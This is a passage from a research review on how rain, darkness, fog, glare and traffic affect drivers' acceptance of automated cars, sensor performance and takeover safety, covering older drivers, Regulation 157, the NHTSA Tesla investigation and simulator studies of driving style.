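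In the example at the start of this section, the fifth drive should score 2 if the losses add up and 5 if only the largest loss counts. If the losses add up, the predicted score is the sum of the rain, darkness and traffic ratings minus twice the dry-day rating. If each rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the fifth rating and this prediction has a standard deviation of 2 × √8, or about 5.7 points. To detect a 3-point difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the experiment needs (2.8 × 5.7 ÷ 3)² people, or about 28.

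That is the minimum number of people. If the true score is 3.5, halfway between the two predictions, the difference to detect is 1.5 points and the experiment needs about four times as many people. It would also need more if drivers differ widely in how they combine conditions.

The rain and traffic should be heavy enough to lower ratings, but neither should bring most ratings close to zero on its own. If either did, the combined rating could hardly fall further, and the worst-part pattern would appear whatever people felt. Researchers should run a pilot study to set these levels and check that participants find the dark drive harder than the daytime one.

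If the fifth drive scored below 2, the experiment would show that the conditions reinforce each other but not which ones do. Finding that out would take three more drives, one for each pair of conditions.

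## Older drivers and other differences between people

Researchers studying difficult driving conditions have looked at age more closely than at any other personal difference. Many older drivers avoid driving at night, in heavy rain and at busy times, so a car that could drive itself then would help them more than most, but needing this help does not seem to make them accept it. Haghzare, Campos and colleagues (2021), in *Older adults’ acceptance of fully automated vehicles*, gave 36 people with a mean age of 73 simulated drives in clear weather, rain and heavy traffic, and found that acceptance fell with age. Participants over 80 expected less of the car than those aged 65 to 70, and the harder conditions lowered their expectations further.

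### What older drivers avoid

The AAA Foundation (2024), an American road safety charity, calls a decision not to drive at night or on motorways strategic self-regulation, because the driver makes it before setting off. *Investigation of older driver's take-over control performance in highly automated vehicles*, by Li, Blythe and colleagues, also lists rain, snow and fog among the situations that older people may avoid. Researchers disagree on whether avoiding these situations makes older drivers safer.

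One in four older drivers use unlit roads at night although they are uncomfortable doing so, according to the New Zealand AA Research Foundation's *Insights into older driver safety and mobility* (2023). *Naturalistic driving study analysing the effect of rainfall on driving behaviour* (2016) monitored 190 drivers aged 75 and over for one to 12 months. They drove less on days with 10 to 20 mm of rain but more on days with 1 to 2 mm. Daily totals cannot show whether a driver waited for a shower to pass, so people may avoid driving in rain more than these figures suggest.

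Automation could therefore let some older people take trips they now miss, and make other trips less unpleasant. The benefit would be greatest at Level 4, because a Level 3 car may return control to an older driver in the kind of heavy rain they would have stayed at home to avoid. Li and colleagues studied takeovers of this kind.

### Needing automation and wanting it

If need leads to acceptance, people who find driving hard should be keener on automation. *Predicting Autonomous Shuttle Acceptance in Older Drivers* (2021) partly tested this by asking 104 drivers with a mean age of 74 to rate how difficult they found eight driving situations. The lowest rating meant that a situation was so difficult they no longer drove in it. The ratings helped to predict the drivers' intention to use automated vehicles, but the model explained only about 6% of the variation in intention. Difficulty was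 no longer a significant predictor in a larger model that included optimism about technology and perceived barriers to using automated vehicles. Neither age nor scores on a test of mental flexibility predicted intention in the simpler models.

Everyone in the study had a valid licence and had driven in the previous six months, so people who had given up driving could not take part, though they might want automation most.

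Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, expected older people to trust a self-driving car more on risky trips, because its benefits would be more obvious. They asked 86 younger people (mean age 28) and 52 older people (mean age 72) to read eight short stories about someone travelling in such a car. The stories differed in risk (through traffic density or speed), in whether the car failed, and in whether the traveller had a physical impairment, such as a broken foot.

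Riskier trips lowered trust by a similar amount in both age groups. Participants also trusted the car less when the person in the story was impaired. The paper states the opposite at one point, but its figures and later discussion show lower trust. Rovira and colleagues suggest that participants thought an impaired person could not make up for the car's failures. If so, the frailty that makes automation useful to older drivers could also make them more reluctant to rely on it.

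Older readers lost less trust in the car than younger ones when it failed. Some older drivers may therefore trust a car too much after it makes a mistake, even if others trust it too little to begin with.

Arthanat (2024), in *I Would Like to Be in Control*, came closer to asking what older people would choose on a particular trip. In a survey, 528 people aged 65 and over picked the level of automation they would want in their own car in each of 16 driving scenarios. Readiness was low overall. 52.7% fell between no automation and driver assistance, 35.9% fell between partial and conditional automation (Levels 2 and 3), and 11.3% chose more. These percentages combine the scenarios, so they do not show whether people wanted more help when driving was harder.

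### Older drivers in simulated rain and traffic

Haghzare and colleagues studied regular drivers aged 65 to 90 who had never used high-level automation. Participants sat in a full-sized Audi A3 in a Toronto simulator, surrounded by projected scenery. Each person completed a drive of about ten minutes in clear daytime, in rain and in high traffic, once driving manually and once with the car in full control. The automation drove conservatively and made no mistakes.

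After each condition, participants answered a questionnaire about their acceptance of that automated drive. Before and after the automated driving, they also rated their comfort with fully automated cars in general.

*Self-Driving Towards the Future* (2021), UHN Research's own account of the experiment, describes the rain as heavy and mentions special equipment for simulating rain and glare, so the wet drive may have been more convincing than in most simulators. Neither this account nor the paper's abstract says the rain drive took place at night. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how older drivers feel about automation in rain and traffic, but not in the dark.

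Acceptance fell significantly with age and with the difference between how a participant drove and how the car drove, especially in deceleration. The paper's abstract does not list rain or traffic as having a significant effect on acceptance, but the paper reports that participants over 80 expected the car to perform less well in these conditions. Research2Reality, a science news site, reports that rain and traffic lowered everyone's expectations, but the paper's highlights, which are more reliable, mention this effect only for the over-80s.

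One possible reason is that the oldest drivers judge the car by their own experience. An 82-year-old who struggles to see through a wet windscreen may assume that the car will struggle too, and may also feel less able to take over safely if it does. Haghzare and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these explanations.

The finding also relies on very few people. Participants' ages had a standard deviation of about six years, so if they followed a bell curve, only roughly four or five of the 36 would have been 80 or over. One unusually anxious person can considerably change the average of such a small group.

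The experiment included no younger drivers, so it cannot show whether a 70-year-old accepts automation less than a 40-year-old. *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026), however, found a slight tendency for older people to report less discomfort in simulated traffic. Its 28 participants were aged 20 to 72, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Acceptance might start to fall only very late in life, or the two small samples might have differed.

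Haghzare and colleagues conclude that older people's acceptance is generally high if the car is reliable and they have seen that it is. The car in the Toronto experiment never failed, so the experiment cannot show how readily older people would accept one that made mistakes in the rain.

### Why the car's driving style mattered most on an empty road

People whose driving differed more from the car's had a more negative attitude to automation, and this link was strongest on the clear daytime road with no traffic. This may seem surprising, since one might expect drivers to care most about how a car brakes when the road is wet and braking is difficult.

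On an empty, dry road, people can drive in their own style. Some drive briskly and brake late, while others start slowing well before a junction. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead largely sets everyone's speed, and rain makes most people slow down. Drivers' styles should be more alike in these conditions, so fewer people should have a large mismatch between their own style and the automated car's.

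Less variation in style mismatch would weaken its correlation with attitude even if people minded a given mismatch just as much. Suppose the correlation has a strength of 0.5 on the empty road. If traffic halves the spread in mismatch and changes nothing else, the strength falls to about 0.28.

Drivers may also judge the car by a different standard in difficult conditions. On an easy road, a driver can assume the car will cope, so she notices that it brakes more abruptly than she would. In rain, she wants to know whether it can stop at all, and she may be glad if it drives more cautiously than she does. This would fit the ranking Nordhoff and colleagues proposed, in which people look for comfort once they feel safe.

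Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring how much acceptance falls in each condition for the same difference between the car's braking and the driver's own. If acceptance falls just as much in rain, the weaker correlation comes from drivers behaving more alike, and matching the car to its driver would still help those who brake differently from it. If acceptance falls less in rain, matching the driver's style would help less in rain.

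It is also uncertain whether the mismatch caused the negative attitudes. Research2Reality reports that drivers who braked cautiously were more negative about automation. The car drove conservatively, so its style should have been closer to theirs than to most people's. It may still have braked harder than they did, or cautious people may dislike giving up control however the car brakes. The institute's researchers recommend customising automated driving to each user, but assigning people automated driving styles at random would better test whether a mismatch causes negative attitudes.

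Older passengers care about how a car drives. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people over 60 after a ride in Delft in a car that seemed automated but had a human operator. Influences on their comfort included driving style, the road environment and their experience of the ride. The researchers recommend smooth, cautious driving that anticipates events.

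### What changes with experience

In the Toronto experiment, acceptance rose from 25% before the automated drives to 39% afterwards, according to Research2Reality, but the increase was not statistically significant. Those percentages match 9 and 14 of the 36 participants. Even if five people had changed their minds in favour and nobody against, the result would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level, so the experiment was too small to tell a useful gain from chance. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers may also have been more open to automation than most people their age.

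Other studies found clearer gains. *Older Drivers' Experience With Automated Vehicle Technology*, an interim analysis of 69 older drivers, found that trust and perceived safety increased after people had used an automated simulator or ridden in an automated shuttle. In *Acceptance and Trust*, first-time users of a real Level 3 car also accepted and trusted it more after one drive on a German motorway.

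These first encounters can take place in very easy conditions. The shuttle in *Predicting Autonomous Shuttle Acceptance in Older Drivers* travelled around a bus depot at about 15 miles per hour for ten minutes, in good weather and with no other vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians. A safety operator explained the shuttle's features during the ride, so the explanation as well as the driving could have contributed to any change in attitude.

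The L3Pilot project, which also ran the 17-country survey of drivers' intentions, studied what happens after people first use an automated car. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020) had 31 people with a mean age of 37 use a simulated Level 3 car on six days. Participants could switch the system on and off as they liked and bring things to do. The researchers compared the four shorter drives, of 30 to 35 minutes each, and left out the two long, monotonous ones.

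| Share of the time with the system active | First session | Sixth session |
|---|---|---|
| Doing something other than driving | 68% | About 80% |
| Using the hands for another activity | 32% | 63% |
| Looking at the road | 30% | About 20% |

Drivers' trust and perceived safety rose until the fourth session, after which trust fell somewhat. Drivers already had the system on for about 90% of the time it was available, so their use of it hardly changed, but they became more willing to ignore the road. They did not get better at taking over, although the takeovers were easy and came with 15 seconds' warning.

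*L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, summarises this experiment and two others on repeated use, one with a hidden human driver and one in the project's road trials. Overall, people got used to automation over several drives and came to trust it. In a five-day study by Large and colleagues, participants gave their highest ratings of trust and acceptance on the last day, even though they had experienced an unexpected emergency handover the day before.

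Time alone does little to change how comfortable people feel in an automated car. Beggiato and colleagues brought their 28 participants back after a year to ride through the same simulated city, pressing a lever to show how uncomfortable they felt. Their average discomfort on the two city drives had a correlation of 0.71, so those who disliked the first ride generally disliked the second. The group's average ratings in each traffic scenario also looked very similar, so one successful ride had apparently done little to make people more comfortable a year later.

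This does not contradict the L3Pilot results, because the participants had not practised in between. *Trust in automated driving systems*, a review by researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), concludes that the order and perceived quality of drives shape trust, as well as the time spent using the system. A driver whose first wet trip goes badly may react differently from one who has already had ten good ones.

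### Does acceptance recover in bad weather?

None of these studies shows that people become more accepting of automation in heavy rain or traffic jams. The simulated car that Metz and colleagues used was not designed for heavy rain and would have signalled the driver to take over. The takeovers in the shorter drives had other causes, such as roadworks, missing lane markings and motorway exits. Three of those drives included traffic jams of five to ten minutes, but the questionnaires covered each drive as a whole, so they did not measure acceptance in jams separately.

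Haghzare and colleagues included only one automated drive in rain. Their before-and-after comparison concerned automated cars in general, so it could not show whether people felt better about automation in rain. The only evidence from bad weather itself suggests the opposite. In the experiment by Tomasevic and colleagues, riding through a single foggy stretch made people keener to drive themselves.

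Owning an automated car may not fill the gap. If automated driving is unavailable in heavy rain, the owner gains no experience of it in those conditions, however long she keeps the car. She learns only that she has to take over. An older driver who stays at home on wet days learns even less. If a software update later allows the car to drive itself in heavy rain, both drivers will be judging something new to them, perhaps after years of trusting the automation in dry weather.

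An experiment could test whether that trust carries over. Older drivers would first rate their willingness to use automation during a short drive in rain. Half of them, chosen at random, would then practise on five dry days and the other half on five wet days, and everyone would repeat the first drive. If both groups became equally willing, practice in dry weather would be enough. If only the wet-weather group became more willing, a dry-weather demonstration would prepare drivers poorly for rain. The car should occasionally make a small mistake, because a perfect car would make recovery look too easy.

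### Personality, technology and the pleasure of driving

Beggiato and colleagues offer the best evidence on how personal traits matter in particular traffic situations, though they did not vary the weather. Their city drives included roadworks, vehicles cutting in, red lights and a merge onto a fast road. In separate drives, the car came up close behind a slower truck.

Initial trust in automation had the strongest link with comfort. People who began with more trust reported less discomfort, with correlations of −0.53 and −0.38 in the two city drives and −0.34 and −0.24 in the truck drives. The researchers did not test the difference between the city and truck drives, and 28 people are too few to establish it. If the difference is real, perhaps trust matters more when a situation is open to interpretation. A passenger approaching a red light has to guess whether the car has detected it, whereas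 almost anyone would be uneasy a few metres behind a truck.

The correlations were weaker for affinity for technology, meaning a person's tendency to engage with technical systems (−0.12 to −0.31), and for a more assertive driving style (−0.03 to −0.28). Beggiato and colleagues examined seven characteristics across four drives. Only three of the 28 correlations were statistically significant, two for trust and one for gender, and chance alone would produce one or two on average.

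Large surveys avoid small samples, but their questions are usually about automation in general. Nordhoff and Lehtonen (2025), in *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles*, surveyed 9,339 people in nine countries and found that personality had only small effects. They conclude that designing Level 3 cars around customers' personalities may do little to increase acceptance. A trait with little influence overall could still matter in rain, but their survey was not designed to test this. Halama and colleagues studied personality together with type of road, but nearly all their drivers were keen on technology, so there were few reluctant people to compare them with.

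Enjoyment of driving ought to depend on the road as well. Someone who loves driving might happily let the car take over in a traffic jam but refuse on an empty mountain pass. The L3Pilot simulator study could not test this because its participants said they did not enjoy motorway driving. No one seems to have compared keen and reluctant drivers in both wet and dry weather.

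## Whether the car and the driver can cope in bad conditions

Drivers have good reason to be wary of automation in thick fog. Some new cars fail to brake for obstacles in these conditions, and people who take over from the automation often come close to crashing. In tests, ordinary rain causes much less trouble for both cars and drivers. Researchers who study acceptance have rarely looked at low sun, but it is one of the conditions that led to a US investigation into crashes with automation switched on.

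### How weather and light affect the sensors

Automated cars detect their surroundings with cameras, often radar, and in some models lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses.

A camera needs light from other sources, which at night are only headlights and street lamps. A low sun can overexpose the image and hide anything that appears near the sun. Drops on the lens blur part of the view, and spray from a lorry can hide the lorry from the camera.

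Lidar emits its own light, so it works as well at night as by day. Droplets in fog and spray scatter its laser pulses, so less light reaches the vehicle ahead and less comes back. A thick cloud of spray can also return an echo that the software mistakes for an object.

Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. Darkness doesn't affect them, and fog barely does, because fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than the waves. Heavy rain weakens the waves somewhat. Ordinary radar also gives a coarse picture, which makes it hard to tell a stopped car from a road sign.

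USDOT's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather Found Radar and Camera* (2022) summarises track tests of five Level 2 models in Ohio in 2018 and 2019. Water on the road rarely stopped the cars from detecting lane lines. When rain was falling, some cars treated it as an obstacle and braked, sometimes very hard, while others lost track of the vehicle ahead and sped up. They usually corrected themselves soon afterwards, though a driver following another vehicle closely might have taken over before then. Ice over the sensors disabled every car.

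ADAC, a German motoring club, tested six newer cars in a hall that can produce downpours, thick fog and the glare of a low sun. The cars approached obstacles at 30 km/h and had to brake by themselves. None passed every test, according to Avto-magazin's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026). A Mercedes-Benz CLA did best and stopped in time even in thick fog. A Tesla, which has only cameras, coped with rain and light fog. In harder tests it detected the obstacle or warned the driver, but did not make an emergency stop. A Nio with both radar and a camera reacted too little or not at all when visibility fell below 20 metres. A BYD barely reacted in heavy rain and thick fog, and did not warn that its system had stopped working.

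Emergency braking is a separate function from automated driving, but it relies on many of the same sensors. The ADAC results suggest that whether automation can cope with rain depends on the car. A driver can't tell how well her car will cope from the number of sensors it has.

Rain may also affect camera software less than people assume. *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (2025) tested several object-detection programs on a public collection of driving images. Rain did not reduce their performance overall. Some programs detected medium-sized objects better in rain and large ones slightly worse. They located objects less accurately but misidentified fewer of them.

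That result probably overstates how well the software performs. The images have only a broad weather label, so drizzle and downpours are grouped together. And if the people who marked up the images could not see a distant pedestrian through the rain, the software's failure to detect that pedestrian would not count as an error.

### How Regulation 157 handles poor visibility

In countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, a Level 3 motorway system must meet *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which made it mainly a rule for traffic jams, as the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains in *ALKS*. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when it has to make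 a safe stop.

The regulation ties a car's top speed to how far ahead it can reliably detect something:

| Top speed | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

These distances assume that the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, that comes to 130 metres. The remaining 20 metres give the system about half a second to react.

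The same calculation shows how much the car should slow down in rain. If rain halves the detection range from 150 to 75 metres, the safe speed in the table is 90 km/h. If the range stays at 150 metres but standing water limits braking to 3 m/s², the safe speed is about 103 km/h, with the same half-second to react. If both happen at once, it is about 71 km/h.

The United Nations regulation requires the system to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down, not switching on or handing control back to the driver. Each manufacturer describes its own method, which independent testers assess, so two approved cars may behave quite differently in the same rain. The regulation also lists bad weather among the unplanned events that can require the driver to take over.

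### What systems on the road will do

The Level 3 systems sold so far work in a much narrower range of conditions than Regulation 157 permits. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) compares three of them. The last column adds what had changed by late 2026.

| System | Top speed | Where it works | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 50 km/h | Congested divided highways | Japan, from 2021 |
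| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 60 km/h at first, later 95 in Germany | Mapped, divided highways | Germany from 2022, California and Nevada from 2023; absent from the new S-Class and revised EQS |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | Mapped, divided motorways | Germany, from 2024; absent from the facelifted 7 Series |

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot has the clearest published limits on weather and light. The California DMV allows it only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. The DMV prohibits its use in heavy rain, heavy fog or any other weather that would affect the system, as well as on flooded roads and in construction zones. The system has lidar and a wetness sensor in the wheel well. Hua and colleagues note that Honda's system may ask the driver to take over when the weather changes or the traffic clears.

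BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both stepped back from Level 3, at least for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW blames weak demand. Mercedes-Benz's technology chief told reporters that Drive Pilot had been of limited practical use, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Drive Pilot cost German buyers between €5,000 and €9,000. Customers may have turned down Level 3 because they could seldom use it rather than because they feared it, so its poor sales are weak evidence about acceptance in bad weather.

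By contrast, drivers can use Level 2 systems almost everywhere. One older Mercedes-Benz manual describes a system that controls speed and distance at up to 120 mph, or 130 mph with an optional package, but warns that it may fail in rain, snow, fog, heavy spray or glare. For its current assistance systems, Mercedes-Benz tells drivers that they remain responsible and must observe the limits in the owner's manual.

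Robotaxi operators have to plan for rain. Gordon (2026) reports in *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?* that Waymo's cars have wipers for their sensors and a radar that forms more detailed images than ordinary car radar. Live weather maps help the cars avoid roads with flash floods. They can still fail in heavy rain, and Gordon mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car that became hopelessly confused in a downpour.

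### The Tesla investigation

The most serious official action over poor visibility concerns a Level 2 system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating the system in October 2024 after four crashes. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time of its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

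Tesla's system relies entirely on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when they can no longer work properly and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until just before impact. The system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

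In March 2026 the regulator moved the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

In a letter to Tesla that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked about glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation is not about ordinary rain or darkness, which NHTSA noted that wipers and headlights may deal with. NHTSA added that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not cope with the conditions, or that they had to step in.

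Fog and heavy rain look dangerous to drivers. A low sun on a dry road blinds the cameras, but it may seem only a nuisance to a driver who has pulled down the visor. If so, drivers' reluctance to use automated driving protects them least in the conditions that look easiest to them.

### Why crash records cannot yet settle the matter

In principle, crash records could show whether automation or people cope better with rain and darkness. *Cracking the Code of Car Crashes* (2025) compared 534 crashes of automated vehicles in California with 82,030 crashes of human-driven ones, all between July 2021 and December 2022. The automated vehicles crashed more often on clear days in July and August, and a higher proportion of their night-time crashes caused no injuries.

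These figures do not show that automated vehicles are worse in sunshine or better in rain, because the study lacks data on how far either group drove in each condition. California has little rain in July and August, and companies may have tested mostly in good weather. The crash records also came from different sources, with makers reporting the automated crashes and police and insurers supplying many of the human ones.

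The researchers then made the groups equal in size by generating artificial crashes that blend the features of real ones. These made up more than 99% of the automated-vehicle crashes in the analysis, but they add no information about how automated vehicles behave in rain.

An invented example shows how much the missing distances matter:

| | Human-driven | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distance in rain | 10% | 2% |
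| Share of crashes in rain | 20% | 6% |
| Crash rate in rain, compared with dry weather | 2.25 times | 3.1 times |

Rain raises the automated cars' crash rate more than it raises the rate for human drivers. Only 6% of the automated cars' crashes happen in rain, but they do very little of their driving in it. They could still be safer than human drivers in rain. If their overall crash rate were half the human rate, their rate in rain would be three quarters of the human rate in rain.

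Hua and colleagues found no US crash reports involving the Mercedes-Benz or BMW Level 3 systems up to June 2025. That is reassuring about slow traffic on dry days, though very few cars had the technology. It has no bearing on wet nights, because a system that cannot be switched on in heavy rain cannot have automated crashes in those conditions.

A fair comparison would need the distance driven in each mode, broken down by weather, light, speed and type of road, and the same definition of a crash for each mode. Even the current US investigation may not produce this, because NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather.

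### Taking over in rain, snow and fog

At Level 3, the driver's performance matters as much as the car's. Li and colleagues tested how 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81 took over from a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers read aloud from a tablet while the car drove at 30 mph on a city road or 60 mph on a motorway. After a minute, the car prompted them to take over. A stationary car was blocking the lane 20 seconds ahead, and they had to change lanes to avoid it.

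Each person did this in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Drivers had 75 collisions or near-collisions, which included any pass that left less than 1.5 seconds to impact. Fifty happened in fog, 23 in snow, and two in rain and clear weather combined.

Drivers took over about equally quickly in every kind of weather. They first steered or used a pedal after about four seconds on average, and the differences between conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.131). According to the paper's abstract, bad weather lengthened takeover time, but the clear slowdown came later, when drivers had to decide to change lanes.

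The distances in the experiment explain why. For the motorway, the third and fourth columns below show what would happen if the car kept to 60 mph:

| Weather | Visibility | Obstacle comes into view after | Time left to reach it | Average driver signalled after | Collisions and near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 0 s | 20 s | 8.8 s | 0 |
| Rain | 400 m | 5 s | 15 s | 12.3 s | 0 |
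| Snow | 200 m | 13 s | 7 s | 18.6 s | 14 |
| Fog | 100 m | 16 s | 4 s | 21.0 s | 29 |

In fog, drivers had their hands on the wheel long before they could see the danger. The takeover message gave no reason, so they did not know what to look for, and only about four seconds of the 20-second warning were useful. Drivers who slowed down had a little more time, which is how the average driver could signal 21 seconds after the message.

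Older drivers took 4.3 seconds to take over, compared with 3.6 seconds for younger drivers. The delay did not lead to more collisions or near-collisions in clear weather or rain, where each age group had one. In snow, however, older drivers had 17 and younger drivers had six. In fog the totals were nearly equal, at 26 for older drivers and 23 for younger drivers, perhaps because the obstacle appeared too late for almost anyone to respond safely.

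The simulator exaggerated some dangers and left out others. The car kept its full speed in fog, although Regulation 157 would require a real car to slow down. It also detected a stationary car 536 metres away. A real system with a range of 150 metres would have less than six seconds' notice at 60 mph, and would have to stop by itself. The simulated road was also never slippery. The experiment is therefore better evidence about driving into fog straight after a takeover than about how a Level 3 car should deal with an obstacle.

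Crashes like these might not count as automated ones. NHTSA's Tesla investigation includes a crash if the system was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. If a driver took over after 4 seconds and hit the obstacle at 20 seconds, the system would have been off for 16 seconds and the crash would fall outside that window.

### Why other studies found no effect of weather or traffic

A Korean simulator study seems to contradict these results. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of the Influence of Road･Traffic Conditions and Weather on the Take-over*, concluded that only bends affected takeovers, and that weather and traffic did not.

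Their 52 drivers each took over nine times on a simulated motorway, after doing a visual search task on a screen. Four of the situations show the effects of rain and darkness:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Rain | 2.9 s | 3.0 s |

These are the average times until drivers pressed a pedal, all on a straight road with about 16 cars per kilometre in each lane. The wet night combined rain, darkness and fairly dense traffic, which are rarely tested together, and drivers took over only 0.3 seconds later than on a dry day. Neither rain nor darkness had a statistically significant effect.

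However, the conditions were mild. Park and colleagues deliberately kept the rain too light to interfere with normal driving, and the motorway had street lighting at night. When the automation failed, drivers had nothing to avoid and only had to continue in the same lane. Drivers who need only press a pedal have little reason to be slower in rain. In the British experiment, too, weather barely affected how quickly drivers first touched the controls, and the danger came from what they had to do next.

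Bends made steering difficult immediately. On a 600-metre-radius curve, drivers took 7.7 seconds to steer as steadily as they normally did, compared with 4.9 seconds on a straight road. They pressed a pedal about as quickly on both. Drivers also took longer to steer steadily in rain (6.0 seconds, compared with 5.1 without it), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

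The result for traffic is less simple than the conclusion suggests. Traffic had a statistically significant effect on takeover time (p = 0.009), but drivers were unexpectedly slower in the lightest traffic, taking 2.9 seconds compared with 2.6 at the two denser levels. The researchers discounted this because the lightest and heaviest levels did not differ reliably. Traffic always built up in the same order, so drivers may just have become quicker with practice.

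Gold and colleagues found the opposite in *Taking Over Control From Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations* (2016). As Park and colleagues summarise it, 72 drivers needed about 2.5 seconds to take over on an empty three-lane motorway, 3.4 seconds with 10 vehicles per kilometre and 3.5 with 20. Nearly all the increase came between the empty road and the lighter traffic. The experiment with Korean drivers had no empty road, so it could not have detected this increase.

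This can't be the full explanation, because another study in the same summary, by Du and colleagues, found takeover times of 2.2 to 2.3 seconds both on an empty road and with 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. The driver's task may explain the rest. Traffic should matter more when a driver has to find a gap in the next lane than when she can stay in her own.

Evidence on darkness also conflicts. Park and colleagues also describe a small experiment by Lee in which 16 drivers took significantly longer at night (3.3 seconds) than by day (2.9 seconds). They were slower at night even than in fog (3.2 seconds). The larger study may have missed a similar effect because its motorway was lit.

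Averages of two or three seconds measure how soon people touch the controls, so anyone setting a minimum warning time should be careful with them. Hua and colleagues report that about seven seconds may be enough for a safe takeover and that Regulation 157 requires at least ten, but they caution that complex situations may need more. Even 20 seconds was too short in thick fog at full speed.

### Where drivers' choices match the risks

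Drivers' views of automation match the evidence most closely for slow motorway queues in dry daylight. French drivers expected to use automation for 60% of their time in traffic jams, and carmakers designed the first Level 3 systems for these conditions.

Braking tests and takeover results also support drivers' caution about using automation in thick fog. In the study by Tomasevic and colleagues, rain and fog together reduced the odds that drivers were willing to engage automation by three quarters. Refusing automation does not make the trip safe, however, because drivers still have to get through the fog themselves.

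Low sun is the most likely example of a dangerous condition in which drivers still accept automation. The evidence comes from nine crashes in glare or other poor visibility. The drivers had the automation on and may not have realised it was failing. Nobody has measured how willing drivers in general are to use automation in glare.

It is harder to show that drivers make the opposite mistake and refuse automation that would have coped. The most likely example is rain without fog or standing water. People expected to feel much less comfortable in heavy rain, but in tests some cars handled rain well, and drivers took over from the automation almost as safely as in clear weather. However, those tests used different cars and amounts of rain from the ones people imagined, and the BYD failed in a downpour, so drivers are sometimes right to refuse.

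Darkness has no place in the table below. Researchers don't know how it affects acceptance, and the takeover studies disagree.

| | Probably safe | Probably unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Drivers accept** | A slow motorway queue in dry daylight, with a Level 3 system | Low sun, with a Level 2 system that has only cameras |
| **Drivers refuse** | Rain without fog or standing water, in a car that has done well in rain tests (tentative) | Thick fog |

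## How the car should drive in rain, poor visibility and traffic

Some of the unease people feel in an automated car in rain comes from how the car drives. Designers can choose its speed, how hard it corners, its position in the lane and how far it stays behind other vehicles. In the one experiment that compared several driving styles in dry and wet weather, style had a larger effect than rain on how relaxed people felt.

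### Four driving styles on a wet country road

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator with a real car cabin on a moving platform, so that participants could feel the car corner. Of the 42 people recruited, ten stopped early because of motion sickness. The results come from the other 32, whose average age was 29. The simulated road was a five-kilometre copy of a real German country road with more than 30 bends. Four oncoming trucks always appeared at the same places.

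Everyone experienced four automated styles in both clear weather and rain:

- **Cautious:** The car cornered gently, cut bends only slightly and made room for oncoming traffic.
- **Lane-centred:** The car aimed for the middle of its lane at all times.
- **Sporty:** The car cornered harder, cut bends and made almost no extra room for oncoming traffic.
- **Replay:** The car repeated the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded.

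The settings for the first three came from an earlier study of people driving on real country roads. The cautious car kept its sideways acceleration below 3.9 m/s², and the sporty car went up to 5.7 m/s². All the styles had the same target speed and none slowed down for rain, though a gentler car had to slow down more for bends.

People found the cautious style the most comfortable, rating it 8.4 out of 10. The lane-centred style scored 7.9, the replay 7.1 and the sporty style 5.8. People also rated how relaxed they felt during and after each drive. The two ratings used different scales, but a higher number means more relaxed on both.

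| Style | After the drive: dry | After the drive: rain | During the drive: dry | During the drive: rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.86 | 8.37 | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Lane-centred | 7.72 | 7.87 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Replay | 6.80 | 7.32 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Sporty | 6.11 | 5.09 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

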